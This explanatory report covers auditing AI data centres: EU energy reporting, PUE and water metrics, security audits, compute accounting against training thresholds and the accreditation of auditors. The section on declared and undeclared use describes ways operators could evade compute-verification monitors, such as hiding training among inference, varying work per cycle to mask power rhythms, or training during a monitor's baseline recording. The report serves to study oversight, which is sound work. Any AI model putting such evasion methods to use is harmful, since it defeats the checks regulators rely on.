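# Auditing AI Data Centres: Who Approves the Auditors and How Rules Become Enforceable

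## What auditing a data centre involves and who takes part

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that holds computer servers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. A compute-intensive facility is a data centre used mainly for large-scale computing, such as training or running AI models. Auditing a data centre means gathering information about it and judging how far it meets requirements written in advance. These requirements may concern how much electricity and water the site uses, how well its operator protects it against theft and attack, or what its computers do.

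Electricity use explains much of Europe's recent law-making on data centres. EU data centres used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024 and may use 114 by 2030, which would be about 3.2% of the Union's demand, according to International Energy Agency figures in InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). Customers tend to ask for proof of good security. More recently, researchers have asked whether data centres could help governments find out who is training powerful AI models.

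### The parties at one site

Several companies usually share a large site, as at Stargate Abilene in Texas. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres partly through satellite images, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and puts the power available to the computers at 824 megawatts. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, the developer and operator is Crusoe, a former crypto-mining company, and the site has both a connection to ERCOT, the Texas grid, and its own large-scale gas generation. The land is part of a campus named after another company, Lancium. According to Baxtel's *Crusoe*, Crusoe's direct customer is Oracle, which in turn has OpenAI as its customer.

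| Party | What it does | At Abilene | Evidence it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Owns the land or campus | Lancium, going by the campus name | Leases, land and water permits |
| Operator | Runs the building, power and cooling | Crusoe | Meter readings, cooling logs, door records |
| Tenant | Owns the computers in the building | Oracle | Server inventories, usage and billing records |
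| AI developer | Trains and runs models on the computers | OpenAI | Code, training data, test results |
| Grid company | Supplies or manages outside electricity | ERCOT | Records of power drawn from the grid |
| Regulator | Applies the law | Depends on the rule | Filings, permits, past violations |

Some sites are simpler because one company runs both the building and the computers for its own needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which governs energy reporting by data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, calls these "enterprise" data centres. In a "colocation" data centre, the customers bring their own servers and buy space, power and cooling. In a "co-hosting" data centre, the operator also supplies the servers, and the customers run their own software on them.

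Abilene would fit these categories badly. Crusoe would be a colocation operator and Oracle a colocation customer, but neither definition of a customer covers OpenAI, which gets its servers from Oracle rather than from the building's operator. Rules for AI sites have to allow for two or more layers of customer.

### When one party has the duty and another has the evidence

Under the EU regulation, only the operator must report. That makes sense for the electricity entering the building, which the operator meters. But operators also had to report the servers' computing capacity, storage capacity and data traffic, which only the tenants know in a colocation data centre. The Commission foresaw part of this difficulty and let colocation operators collect figures from their customers through an anonymous internal channel. For the first two reporting periods, an operator that could not gather the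 server data could estimate what share of the computer-room floor its figures covered.

Uptime Institute (2025), a technical organisation with about 100 data-centre members, told the Commission that some tenants had refused to give operators their figures because no law required it. Some had also refused contract clauses that would have required it. When tenants did provide figures, operators could not check them. In another version of the briefing, Uptime Institute reported that several hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) had told their landlords not to report any building where they were the sole tenant. The tenants had a reason to withhold data, because the Netherlands had published every form it received for 2024 even though the regulation promises confidentiality for individual sites.

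An industry body collected these complaints in conversation, so nobody can tell from them how common refusal was. EUDCA (2024), the European data-centre trade association, made the same point about equipment that colocation operators cannot access. It also argued that an operator cannot make its clients report serious security incidents on their own servers. The association has an obvious interest in lighter duties. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), from March 2026, is better evidence. It proposed dropping the data-traffic indicators, partly because reporting them was causing trouble for some sections of the industry. Uptime Institute had instead wanted a legal duty on the companies that own the servers. Dropping the indicators would end the dispute but also give up the information.

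Rules about AI models tend to have the opposite mismatch, because the law binds the developer while the company that rents out the computers holds useful records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing data and basic technical data would probably let such a company tell whether a customer is training a large model and measure how much computing the training used. The company could not confirm what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The paper also leaves open how to stop a customer from disguising its work. An auditor with full access to the building but none to the developer's files could therefore learn something about the size of a training run but very little about its content.

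### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, classifies checks by how the checker is related to what is being checked. In a self-assessment, the auditee (the company or site under examination) checks itself or uses a consultant who works under its control. In a customer audit, the checker has an interest in using the site. For example, a bank might send its own security staff before renting space. A third-party audit requires a body that is independent of the operator and has no interest in using the site.

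ISO/IEC group regulators with customers because both look after users' interests. When designing an audit regime, it is better to treat government inspection separately, because an inspector may have a legal right of entry and may be able to order changes. A customer who finds a fault can renegotiate or leave, and a private auditor enters under a contract.

The words for the paperwork cause a good deal of confusion:

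- Attestation is a signed statement that information is true. It may come from the auditee alone, in which case ISO/IEC call it a declaration.
- Certification is an auditor's formal statement that an auditee meets a standard.
- Accreditation is a formal finding by a higher body that an auditor is competent and impartial for a stated kind of audit.
- Registration is entry on an official list of auditors, and it may involve little or no test of competence.

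Companies do not keep to these meanings. Forvis Mazars' *Data centre assurance and accreditation*, a consultancy's guide to the evidence customers expect, covers certification to the security standard ISO 27001, independent reports on a company's controls (known as SOC 2) and simulated cyberattacks. It applies "accreditation" to the data centre, although under ISO/IEC's definition only an auditor or a similar body can be accredited. A buyer who reads that a site is "accredited" should therefore ask who examined it and what they examined.

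### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a colocation operator claims a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15. PUE is a site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment, so a perfect score is 1. The operator reports 100 gigawatt-hours for the site and 87 for the computing equipment, which gives a PUE of about 1.15. A prospective tenant wants a third-party audit before relying on that number.

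The auditor begins with the criteria. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the international board that writes auditing standards, makes it a precondition of the work that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. This can be hard to achieve. Uptime Institute complained that the EU's rules left unclear how to count reused heat in the PUE calculation. Two honest auditors could therefore calculate different figures for a site that heats nearby houses.

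The contract has to give the auditor access to the meter rooms, the records and, if the computing load is in dispute, the tenants' equipment. IAASB's other precondition is that the auditor must expect to obtain the evidence it needs, so an auditor that expects to be denied access should refuse the job or narrow its scope.

Then the auditor collects evidence. The EU regulation requires measurement at every supply of energy to the site, including back-up generation. Operators must keep records of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years. In this example, the auditor walks the site and finds a gas generator whose 5 gigawatt-hours the operator had left out of its total. Adding them brings the total to 105 gigawatt-hours and raises the PUE to about 1.21.

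The auditor's chance of finding that generator depends on the assurance level, which is how much confidence the audit is meant to give. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion that the information meets the criteria in all material respects. Limited assurance is substantially lower, and the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggests the information is wrong. For a PUE figure, limited work might mean asking how the operator calculated it and comparing it with last year's, which could easily miss a generator. IAASB notes that most jurisdictions that require sustainability assurance, or plan to, are starting at the limited level and intend to move up later. Readers can't tell from the word "assured" alone which level the auditor applied.

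After the auditor gives an opinion, the operator corrects any problems by restating its figure or installing a meter, and the auditor checks again. If the site already held a certificate, the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it.

The public may see much less than the auditor did, because publication is a separate choice. Under a rating scheme that the Commission announced on 21 September 2026, each large EU data centre would receive a public label with grades for PUE and water use. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) reports that an A for PUE would require a value of 1.15 or less, so this operator would lose its A because of the missing generator. InfoCom points out that the label would not show the site's total electricity use. Most other facts about individual sites would stay confidential.

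The last step is referral to a regulator, and many audits never reach it. The auditor needs legal or contractual permission to share its findings. NTIA, a US government agency that studied AI accountability in 2024, noted that nondisclosure agreements can limit what outside testers of AI systems tell the public. A similar clause could stop a data-centre auditor from reporting what it found.

### The chain of authority

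A complete audit regime involves four bodies. In the PUE example, a trade association might act as the scheme owner, which writes the programme's criteria and rules. It sets the PUE limit at 1.15. An accreditation body approves the auditor. The auditor examines the site and reports a PUE of 1.21. An energy ministry reads the report and fines the operator or orders it to improve its cooling.

The ministry can do this only if it has enforcement authority, meaning the legal power to compel information, order changes, impose penalties or withdraw permission to operate. Nothing earlier in the chain creates that power. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditation body may draw its authority from government, but also from contracts, market acceptance or the scheme owner. ISO/IEC adds that a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee in itself. So an accredited auditor can examine a site carefully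 and report a clear failure that nobody has the power to punish. The operator loses its certificate and perhaps a customer, but can keep operating.

Incomplete chains are common. Uptime Institute writes the Tier Standard for data-centre design and operation and has certified more than 150 data centres in the EU against it. This makes it both scheme owner and certifier, which ISO/IEC's definitions allow. Failing to meet the standard is not in itself illegal.

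The EU label has a public scheme owner, and operators have a legal duty to report. Its database would produce grades automatically from the operators' own figures, after member states have had time to check those figures. No site has to reach a minimum grade, so an operator with a G, the lowest, could report it accurately every year and still comply. That may change, because the Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026 on binding minimum standards, and National Law Review expects a legislative proposal in the second quarter of 2027. The label is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), from November, still gives 15 August 2027 as the expected date for the first labels.

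On 29 October 2026, Finland's government proposed a compulsory register of data centres with partial enforcement authority. According to Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026), the National Emergency Supply Agency could order operators to meet their reporting duties and back the order with a conditional fine, but could not forbid anyone to build or run a data centre. These powers are probably enough for a register, but they would be a weak basis for enforcing a rule if a rich operator would rather pay the fine than comply.

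### The decisions a designer must take

Anyone setting up such a regime has to settle the following, and the early answers limit the later ones.

1. What must auditors check, and what result counts as a failure?
2. Who approves the auditors, and how demanding is the test? NTIA warned that credentials which are too strict could shrink the supply of auditors, and that lower standards could make the audits less effective.
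3. Who chooses the auditor for a given site, and who pays the bill?
4. Who inspects the auditors' own work? Financial and environmental auditing have long records on this.
5. Does any public body already have the power to act on a bad report, or does the framework exist only on paper?
6. If the power is missing, which statute, permit or contract could supply it?
7. How often should inspectors visit, and how large must a penalty be before breaking the rule costs an operator more than keeping it?

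## Deciding what auditors must check

Audits of resources, security and the use of computing power need different criteria and records, and often different staff. They also differ in how certain their findings can be. An auditor with good meters can measure a site's electricity use to within a few per cent, but nobody can yet verify with similar confidence that its computers did only what their users declared.

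If a site has 50,000 AI chips and its computing equipment draws a constant 80 megawatts, that is 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network.

### Energy, water and emissions

Over a year of 8,760 hours, the computing equipment uses 700,800 megawatt-hours. At a PUE of 1.25, the whole site uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, of which 175,200 go to cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overhead. That PUE is better than most. Uptime Institute's 2024 survey found an average of 1.56, unchanged for five years, according to *Beyond PUE* (2026). Subodha Kumar, a Temple University researcher interviewed in TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, calls 1.1 to 1.2 excellent and anything above 1.7 poor.

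Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is a site's annual water use in litres divided by its computing energy in kilowatt-hours. At a WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, this site uses about 701 million litres a year, or 1.9 million a day. An auditor who mistakenly multiplied by the site's total energy would get 876 million litres a year.

Whether 1 litre per kilowatt-hour is too much depends on the criteria. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a voluntary industry scheme, starts from a limit of 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour and multiplies it by factors for climate, local water stress and type of water, according to Bureau Veritas' *Audit Preparation for compliance with the Self-Regulatory Initiative* (2023). For a new site that uses drinking water in a cool region, the limit is 0.4 under high water stress, 1.0 under medium-high stress and 2.0 under low stress. This site would therefore exceed the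 limit only under high stress. A WUE measured at the site also excludes any water that power stations use to generate the site's electricity.

Emissions figures depend even more on the rules. If the local grid emits 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the site's electricity causes 262,800 tonnes of emissions a year. But the Pact lets a company measure its renewable energy across all its sites in the EU, so a site on a coal-heavy grid could count as clean because its owner buys wind power in another country. An auditor can confirm the contracts and the calculations without learning much about the power this site draws.

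Bureau Veritas, an inspection company, tells auditors to ask for diagrams of energy and water flows with the meters marked on them, calibration and maintenance records, and an account of any meter failures. The operator should also supply its formulas, conversion factors and an analysis of measurement uncertainty. The records should cover a long enough period, such as 12 months, because efficiency varies with the seasons, as *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) notes. If a site needs much more cooling in July, a PUE from January alone could make it look more efficient than it is over the whole year.

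The records auditors need often don't exist. Only 41% of operators in the Uptime survey tracked their water use. For the others, a first water audit may do little more than get a meter installed.

### How a meter or a boundary changes the result

If the meter for computing energy sits upstream of the battery system that protects the servers from power cuts, it counts the battery system's losses as computing energy. If those losses equal 5% of the true figure, the reported PUE falls from 1.25 to 1.19, and the site looks excellent even though it has saved no energy.

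Changing the boundary has a similar effect. Suppose another company owns the chillers, which account for half of the site's overhead, and the operator leaves their electricity out. The PUE drops to about 1.13.

| Case | Total energy (MWh) | Computing energy (MWh) | PUE | WUE (litres/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct measurement | 876,000 | 700,800 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Computing meter upstream of the batteries | 876,000 | 735,840 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
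| Chillers left outside the boundary | 788,400 | 700,800 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Operator switches off idle servers | 805,920 | 630,720 | 1.28 | 1.11 |

In the last case, the operator has cut computing energy by 10%, and the site uses 70,080 fewer megawatt-hours. But if cooling and other overheads stay the same, both PUE and WUE get worse. A scheme based only on these ratios would penalise the operator, so auditors should also report total energy and total water.

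Meters have errors even when nobody has tampered with them. If each of the two energy meters could be wrong by 1%, a site with a measured PUE of 1.25 could have a true PUE anywhere from about 1.23 to 1.28, so an auditor could not tell whether it met a limit of 1.25. The scheme owner should decide in advance whether a site passes when measurement error leaves the result unclear.

A missing chiller is hard to notice without visiting the site. Bureau Veritas normally expects a site visit at a first audit, but lets the auditor skip it if they record a reason. A stricter scheme would make the first visit compulsory. Bureau Veritas also tells auditors to make their own estimate of each result and to keep their sampling plan from the operator. Both instructions are sensible. Keeping the plan secret matters because an operator that knows which meters the auditor will check can make sure those are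 right.

### Security

According to Heim and colleagues, the cloud company and its customers usually split responsibility for security at a shared site. The cloud company guards the premises, updates and disposes of hardware, keeps customers' work separate and runs the firewalls. Each customer protects its own data, trains its staff and decides who can access what.

A certificate for the building is therefore little help in judging how easily someone could steal an AI model from it. To judge that at Abilene, an auditor would probably need Crusoe's door records, OpenAI's list of people who can copy the model, and access to Oracle's systems in between.

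The criteria should also name the kind of attacker a site must withstand. Heim and colleagues think that good industry practice by both the cloud company and its customer protects against most opportunistic attackers, but is "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hacking groups. They want stricter standards for sites that can train the most advanced models. They give the example of FedRAMP, a US government programme that sets security requirements for cloud services according to how sensitive the use is.

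The checks an auditor must make depend on which attacker the defences are meant to stop. To test defences against an opportunist, an auditor might compare door logs with staff lists, look for missing software updates and check whether former employees' accounts still work. Testing defences against a state would cost far more, because it would take a long simulated attack by skilled people and perhaps checks on the companies that supplied the hardware.

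Either audit can establish that certain protections existed and worked when the auditor tested them, but not that nobody has broken in. A skilled intruder may leave no trace, and a failed simulated attack shows only that one team failed in the time it had.

### ISO 50001, ISO 27001 and SOC 2

A scheme owner doesn't have to write everything from scratch. Three widely used sets of criteria already cover parts of the job.

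| Criteria | What the auditor examines | What the auditor issues | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 50001 | How a company manages energy, including its targets, measurements and efforts to improve | A certificate | Whether the site uses energy efficiently compared with others |
| ISO 27001 | How a company assesses risks to its information and chooses protections | A certificate | Whether the protections would stop a particular attacker |
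| SOC 2 | A service company's controls for security and, if it chooses, for matters such as availability and confidentiality | A report with the auditor's opinion | Whether anyone got past the controls, and how safe the systems outside the report are |

ISO 50001 and ISO 27001 are standards for management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and routines. To get an ISO 50001 certificate, a company must measure its energy performance and keep improving it, but the standard does not set a level it must reach. A site that has cut its PUE from 1.9 to 1.8 could therefore hold a certificate, while the 80-megawatt site could lack one at 1.25 because its managers never wrote down an energy policy.

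To certify an outcome, a scheme needs both a way to measure it and a limit. Bureau Veritas lists ISO 50001 under energy management and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 30134-2, for measuring PUE. The Pact sets the PUE limit at 1.3 for new data centres in cool climates and 1.4 in warm ones. A regulator that required only ISO 50001 would have no PUE limit to enforce.

ISO 27001 has the same weakness. It also lets a company seek a certificate for just one department or building, and leave out protections if it can justify doing so. A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and the list of protections.

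SOC 2 gives the reader more information. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any failures. Type 2 is the best starting point of the three for a regime that needs evidence of what happened at a site. But it is still a report on controls, and the company chooses which of its services the report covers.

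None of the three requires an auditor to find out how much computing went into an AI model, so a scheme owner that wants this checked has to write its own criteria.

### Counting computing power

Rules on AI models usually measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Estimating how many of them a customer or a piece of work has used is called compute accounting. The basic formula is:

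operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. If each of the site's 50,000 chips can do 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40%, the site does 2 × 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^26 operations after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). This site would exceed that threshold in under six days. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it is no longer in force.

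Both thresholds count only the computing used in training. *Beyond Training* argues that a capability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model does much more computing each time it answers. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a model was below the threshold even if it was as capable as one above it.

Each term in the formula needs evidence, even the number of chips. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had fooled inspectors with dummy servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the dummies allegedly carried copied serial-number stickers and stood in for machines already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends checking that machines work,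 looking for tampered labels and confirming the identity of the people who show inspectors round.

Utilisation is harder to determine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. At 90% the example site would reach 10^26 operations in 26 days, and at 1% it would need more than six years.

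In *Thomson* (2026), a developer applies the EU's version of the formula to its own models. For the larger model, it uses utilisation figures measured on a smaller one and gets about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given. The report calls the 30% assumption conservative, but assuming a low utilisation lowers the total, which favours a company that wants to stay under a threshold. The choice made no difference here, because even 100% utilisation would have given 7.1 × 10^23, far below the threshold of 10^25. Auditors should calculate the total at 100% utilisation first, because if that is below the threshold, they don't need to settle what the actual utilisation was.

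An audit report should also state every input to its calculations, so that readers can repeat them. Heim and colleagues estimate that around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need 90 days at 34% utilisation to perform 10^26 operations. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, they would need only about 57 days, and in 90 days they would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a lower speed, but they don't state it.

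Auditors can use the developer's files to check separately how much computation the training used. For many models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens would need about 10^26 operations. If the estimate from the hardware records is twice that, the auditor has reason to ask why.

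### Cloud companies as record keepers

Companies that rent out chips hold much of this evidence, so Heim and colleagues propose requiring them to keep records of large customers, verify what those customers do and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. They compare these duties to those of banks, which must identify their customers and watch for money laundering.

The cloud company would first list the hardware it offers that is powerful enough to train an advanced model. It would check the identity of anyone who wanted to rent that hardware and ask what they planned to do with it. Software would then compare the customer's declaration with data such as power use and network traffic, and staff would follow up on unclear cases.

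Customers can hardly alter the cloud company's own record of how many chips they rented and for how long. They can change their patterns of power use and network traffic, but this would probably slow their work down.

The software is less reliable. In one set of experiments, it identified types of AI work with 95% accuracy. But Heim and colleagues point out that researchers in this field mostly ran the work themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

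The bigger problem is that cloud companies earn money from the customers they would be monitoring. Some also develop AI models or have close ties to companies that do. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's use of its own chips. That would close a loophole, but the company would still be checking itself.

Outside auditors could help with this. Under a plan by Avellar and Grunewald, cloud companies would calculate each large customer's total operations and check them against the chip-hours billed to that customer. They would send the results twice a year to the US export-control agency or to auditors it accredits. A customer could still stay under the limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would probably need to share information.

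### Declared and undeclared use

To verify declared use, an auditor starts from a claim and tests it. To find undeclared use, the auditor has to show that nothing is missing from the claims. Baker and colleagues divide the work into four tasks:

- Check that declared work happened as described.
- Check that declared work follows the rules.
- Check that known sites did no other large-scale work.
- Check that no large sites are hidden.

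Declared work can take little computing to test. Suppose an operator claims that its chips were doing inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. An auditor can pick some of the recorded answers at random and run the model again to see whether the answers match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that checking a sample of 50 batches would take about 0.001% of the daily computing of a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI models. Its most pessimistic estimate is 0.16%.

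A sample of declared work can't include undeclared work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference and 20% for training, while using all of it for one training run. At a 50,000-chip site, the declared 10,000 training chips would need 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, but the real run, using all 50,000, would need 58. The number of chips and the hours of use would still match the declaration.

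The auditor could try to account for every operation. Suppose the operator declares 6 × 10^25 operations over 58 days, and the auditor confirms them all. At 40% utilisation the chips could have done 10^26, which leaves 4 × 10^25 unaccounted for, four times the EU threshold. However, the operator can reply that utilisation was really 24%, in which case nothing is missing. Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to work out a chip's real speed from outside measurements. The chips have counters that would help, but the auditor would have to trust hardware that the operator controls.

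Several groups are working on ways around this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a site. If an auditor later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

Other methods measure electricity use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect this rhythm with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. Because that would mean about three false alarms a day at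 an honest site, the paper also presents a test that combines a whole day's readings.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, and 13% of runs that did this escaped detection for a full day. In a small experiment, this method needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If that held for large models, a 58-day run would take about 112 days if hidden this way.

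These results are promising, but they come from simulated power data. The method looks for a rhythm in power use, which other regular work can also produce. An operator could also smooth out the rhythm by putting batteries between the chips and the meter, perhaps innocently, since this helps the grid. The auditor would then need a meter between the chips and the batteries. Kimpson and colleagues, citing *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), say that a site's total energy use puts only a weak limit on how much computing a dishonest operator could have done.

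Measuring closer to the chip gives a clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a chip drew during permitted work and looked for departures from it. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 50,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on the operator running only permitted work during the first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

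Researchers disagree about how ready these checks are for use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of computing, and its division between training and inference, among the things that can be verified now or soon. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round the technical methods until much more research is done. The disagreement is largely about whether the operator can be expected to cooperate. The board says that rival states would need more secure hardware before they could rely on such checks, but a commercial auditor with a cooperative operator can already learn a lot from bills and logs.

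Auditors have no contract to inspect a data centre that nobody has declared. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared site, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Baker and colleagues add suppliers' records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as other ways to find one. Governments are much better placed than audit firms to use most of these methods. A scheme that relies on private auditors should therefore claim to cover only the sites on its list, and a government should look for others.

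## Deciding who approves the auditors

Most people who read an audit report can't judge the firm that wrote it. A town council that receives a water audit of a data centre doesn't know whether the auditor would have noticed a second supply pipe, or whether the auditor earns consulting fees from the operator. Someone with more time and better access can check this in advance and approve only the firms that pass.

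### Five designs

| Design | Who appoints and funds the approver | What it tests | How it suspends an auditor | Who checks the approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body | Government appoints it; auditors' fees usually pay for most of it | Competence and impartiality for a stated kind of audit | Suspends or withdraws accreditation, for all or part of the auditor's work | Its government, and accreditation bodies from other countries |
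| Statutory oversight board | A law creates it; a ministry or regulator appoints its members; a levy often pays for it | Finished audits, as well as fitness to start | Bars the firm from the work, and can often fine it | The ministry or regulator above it, and the courts |
| Scheme owner | Appoints itself; fees or membership dues pay for it | Knowledge of the scheme's own criteria | Ends a contract and takes the firm off its list | Often nobody |
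| State register or licence | Government appoints it; taxes or registration fees pay for it | Anything from a name and address to a professional exam | Strikes the firm off or revokes its licence | Ministers, the legislature and the courts |
| No approval | There is no approver | Nothing in advance | Nobody can; a client can only hire another firm | Does not apply |

The US defence department relies on a single private body to accredit the assessors of its contractors' cybersecurity. An accreditation body can't itself make anyone use accredited auditors. Unless the law or an operator's customers require an accredited auditor, a firm whose accreditation has been suspended can keep working for that operator.

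An oversight board has legal power over auditors. The US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, for example, inspects finished audits and can fine the audit firms. A board like this needs a statute, permanent staff and enough audits to keep them busy.

Scheme owners can move faster, which helps when a field is new and no accreditation body knows much about it. The UN, for example, has itself approved the verifiers in its carbon-credit scheme. But a scheme owner wants its scheme to grow, and it may lose participants if it suspends a busy auditor. Uptime Institute certifies data centres against its own Tier Standard and has no separate auditor to approve.

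A licence normally involves a harder test than a register such as California's for AI auditors, but the test can cover the wrong subject. In the United States, only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports on a company's security controls. State boards license accountants mainly for their knowledge of accounting, so the licence is weak evidence that a firm would spot a badly configured firewall.

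The designs can be combined. If a ministry opened its register only to accredited firms, the accreditation body would assess their technical competence and the ministry could strike them off.

### Accreditation step by step

ISO/IEC 17011 is the international standard for accreditation bodies. Suppose a firm wants accreditation to certify data centres against ISO 27001, the information-security standard.

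1. **Application.** The firm names the standard, the offices it will work from and the staff it will use. The accreditation body first has to check whether it has assessors who know the field.
2. **Document review.** Assessors read the firm's procedures for choosing audit teams, setting the length of audits, handling complaints and avoiding conflicts of interest. They compare these with ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems.
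3. **Office assessment.** Assessors visit the firm, interview staff and open client files. Here they might discover that the auditor who passed a site had advised its operator six months earlier.
4. **Witnessed audit.** Assessors accompany the firm's team to a client and watch it work. They are judging the auditors, and they don't audit the data centre themselves.
5. **Decision.** People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit the firm and for what kinds of audit.
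6. **Surveillance.** Assessors return at least every two years and repeat the full assessment within five.
7. **Suspension.** If the firm stops meeting the standard, the accreditation body can suspend all or part of its accreditation until it fixes the problem, or withdraw it. The firm can appeal.

Assessors see an audit take place only during the witnessed audit step, and they see few. If a firm does 200 audits a year and assessors watch two, they see 1% of its work. The audit team also knows that the assessors are there, so a team that normally skips the generator yard will probably walk through it that day.

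Accreditation is therefore better at finding firms that don't know how to audit than firms that know how but don't bother. A data-centre scheme could cover part of that gap with back-checks, in which someone else repeats an auditor's measurements after the auditor has left. The scheme owner also needs a rule for certificates that a suspended firm has already issued, since some of the certified sites may need a new audit.

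### Who checks the accreditation body

Accreditation bodies could compete for auditors' fees by being lenient. The EU prevents this through Regulation 765/2008, which allows each member state only one national accreditation body. That body must not operate for profit, compete with the firms it accredits or sell them advice. Auditors must normally apply in the country where they are established, so a firm that fails in France usually can't apply in Belgium instead. The United States has several accreditation bodies, and auditors there can choose among them.

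Each EU government must monitor its national accreditation body. The body must also undergo peer evaluation, in which a team from other countries' accreditation bodies reads its files, interviews its staff and accompanies its assessors on their visits. Once a body has passed, authorities in the other member states must accept its accreditations as equal to those of their own body.

Peers know the work well, which makes them hard to fool. They also have reasons to be lenient, because the body they evaluate today may evaluate them in a few years, and a failure would cast doubt on certificates that their own country accepts. And if no national body knows how to judge an audit of computing power, peer evaluation can't supply that knowledge.

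Outside the EU, recognition depends on agreements between accreditation bodies. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run the agreement for certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to run the agreement for laboratories and inspection. A data-centre audit could rely on the IAF agreement for the ISO 27001 certifier and the ILAC agreement for the laboratory that calibrated the electricity meters.

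The two organisations have now merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), or Global ACI, which began full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) confirms that IAF ceased operations on the same day. Singapore's accreditation body, SAC, told its clients that current accreditations remain valid and that they can use the old IAF and ILAC marks until the new mark is fully adopted. Laws and contracts drafted now should refer to Global ACI "or its successor", because a clause that names only IAF would name an organisation that no longer operates.

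Regional groups sit between the national bodies and Global ACI. APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* describes APAC as the recognised group for Asia and the Pacific. *International Recognition*, by IAAC, the group for the Americas, states that a regional group needs formal recognition by Global ACI before it can join the international system. A certificate for one data centre can thus have four layers of checking above it: the certifier, the national body, the regional group and Global ACI. Normally, only the certifier has audited the data centre on site.

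These agreements make certificates easier to accept abroad, but they don't oblige a government to let a foreign auditor into a site that holds valuable AI models. An auditing regime for such sites may need extra rules on auditors' nationality or security clearance.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI auditors

Accreditation bodies need more than the general rules when they assess auditors in a specialised field. For AI, they can use ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which ISO published in July 2025 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). It applies to firms that use ISO/IEC 42001 to certify AI management systems, which govern how an organisation develops or uses AI.

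ISO's published contents list shows that the extra rules cover conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge auditors must have, remote audits and how to sample organisations with several sites. One annex sets compulsory rules on audit time, and another gives worked examples. Without rules on time, a certifier could win clients by offering a shorter, cheaper audit.
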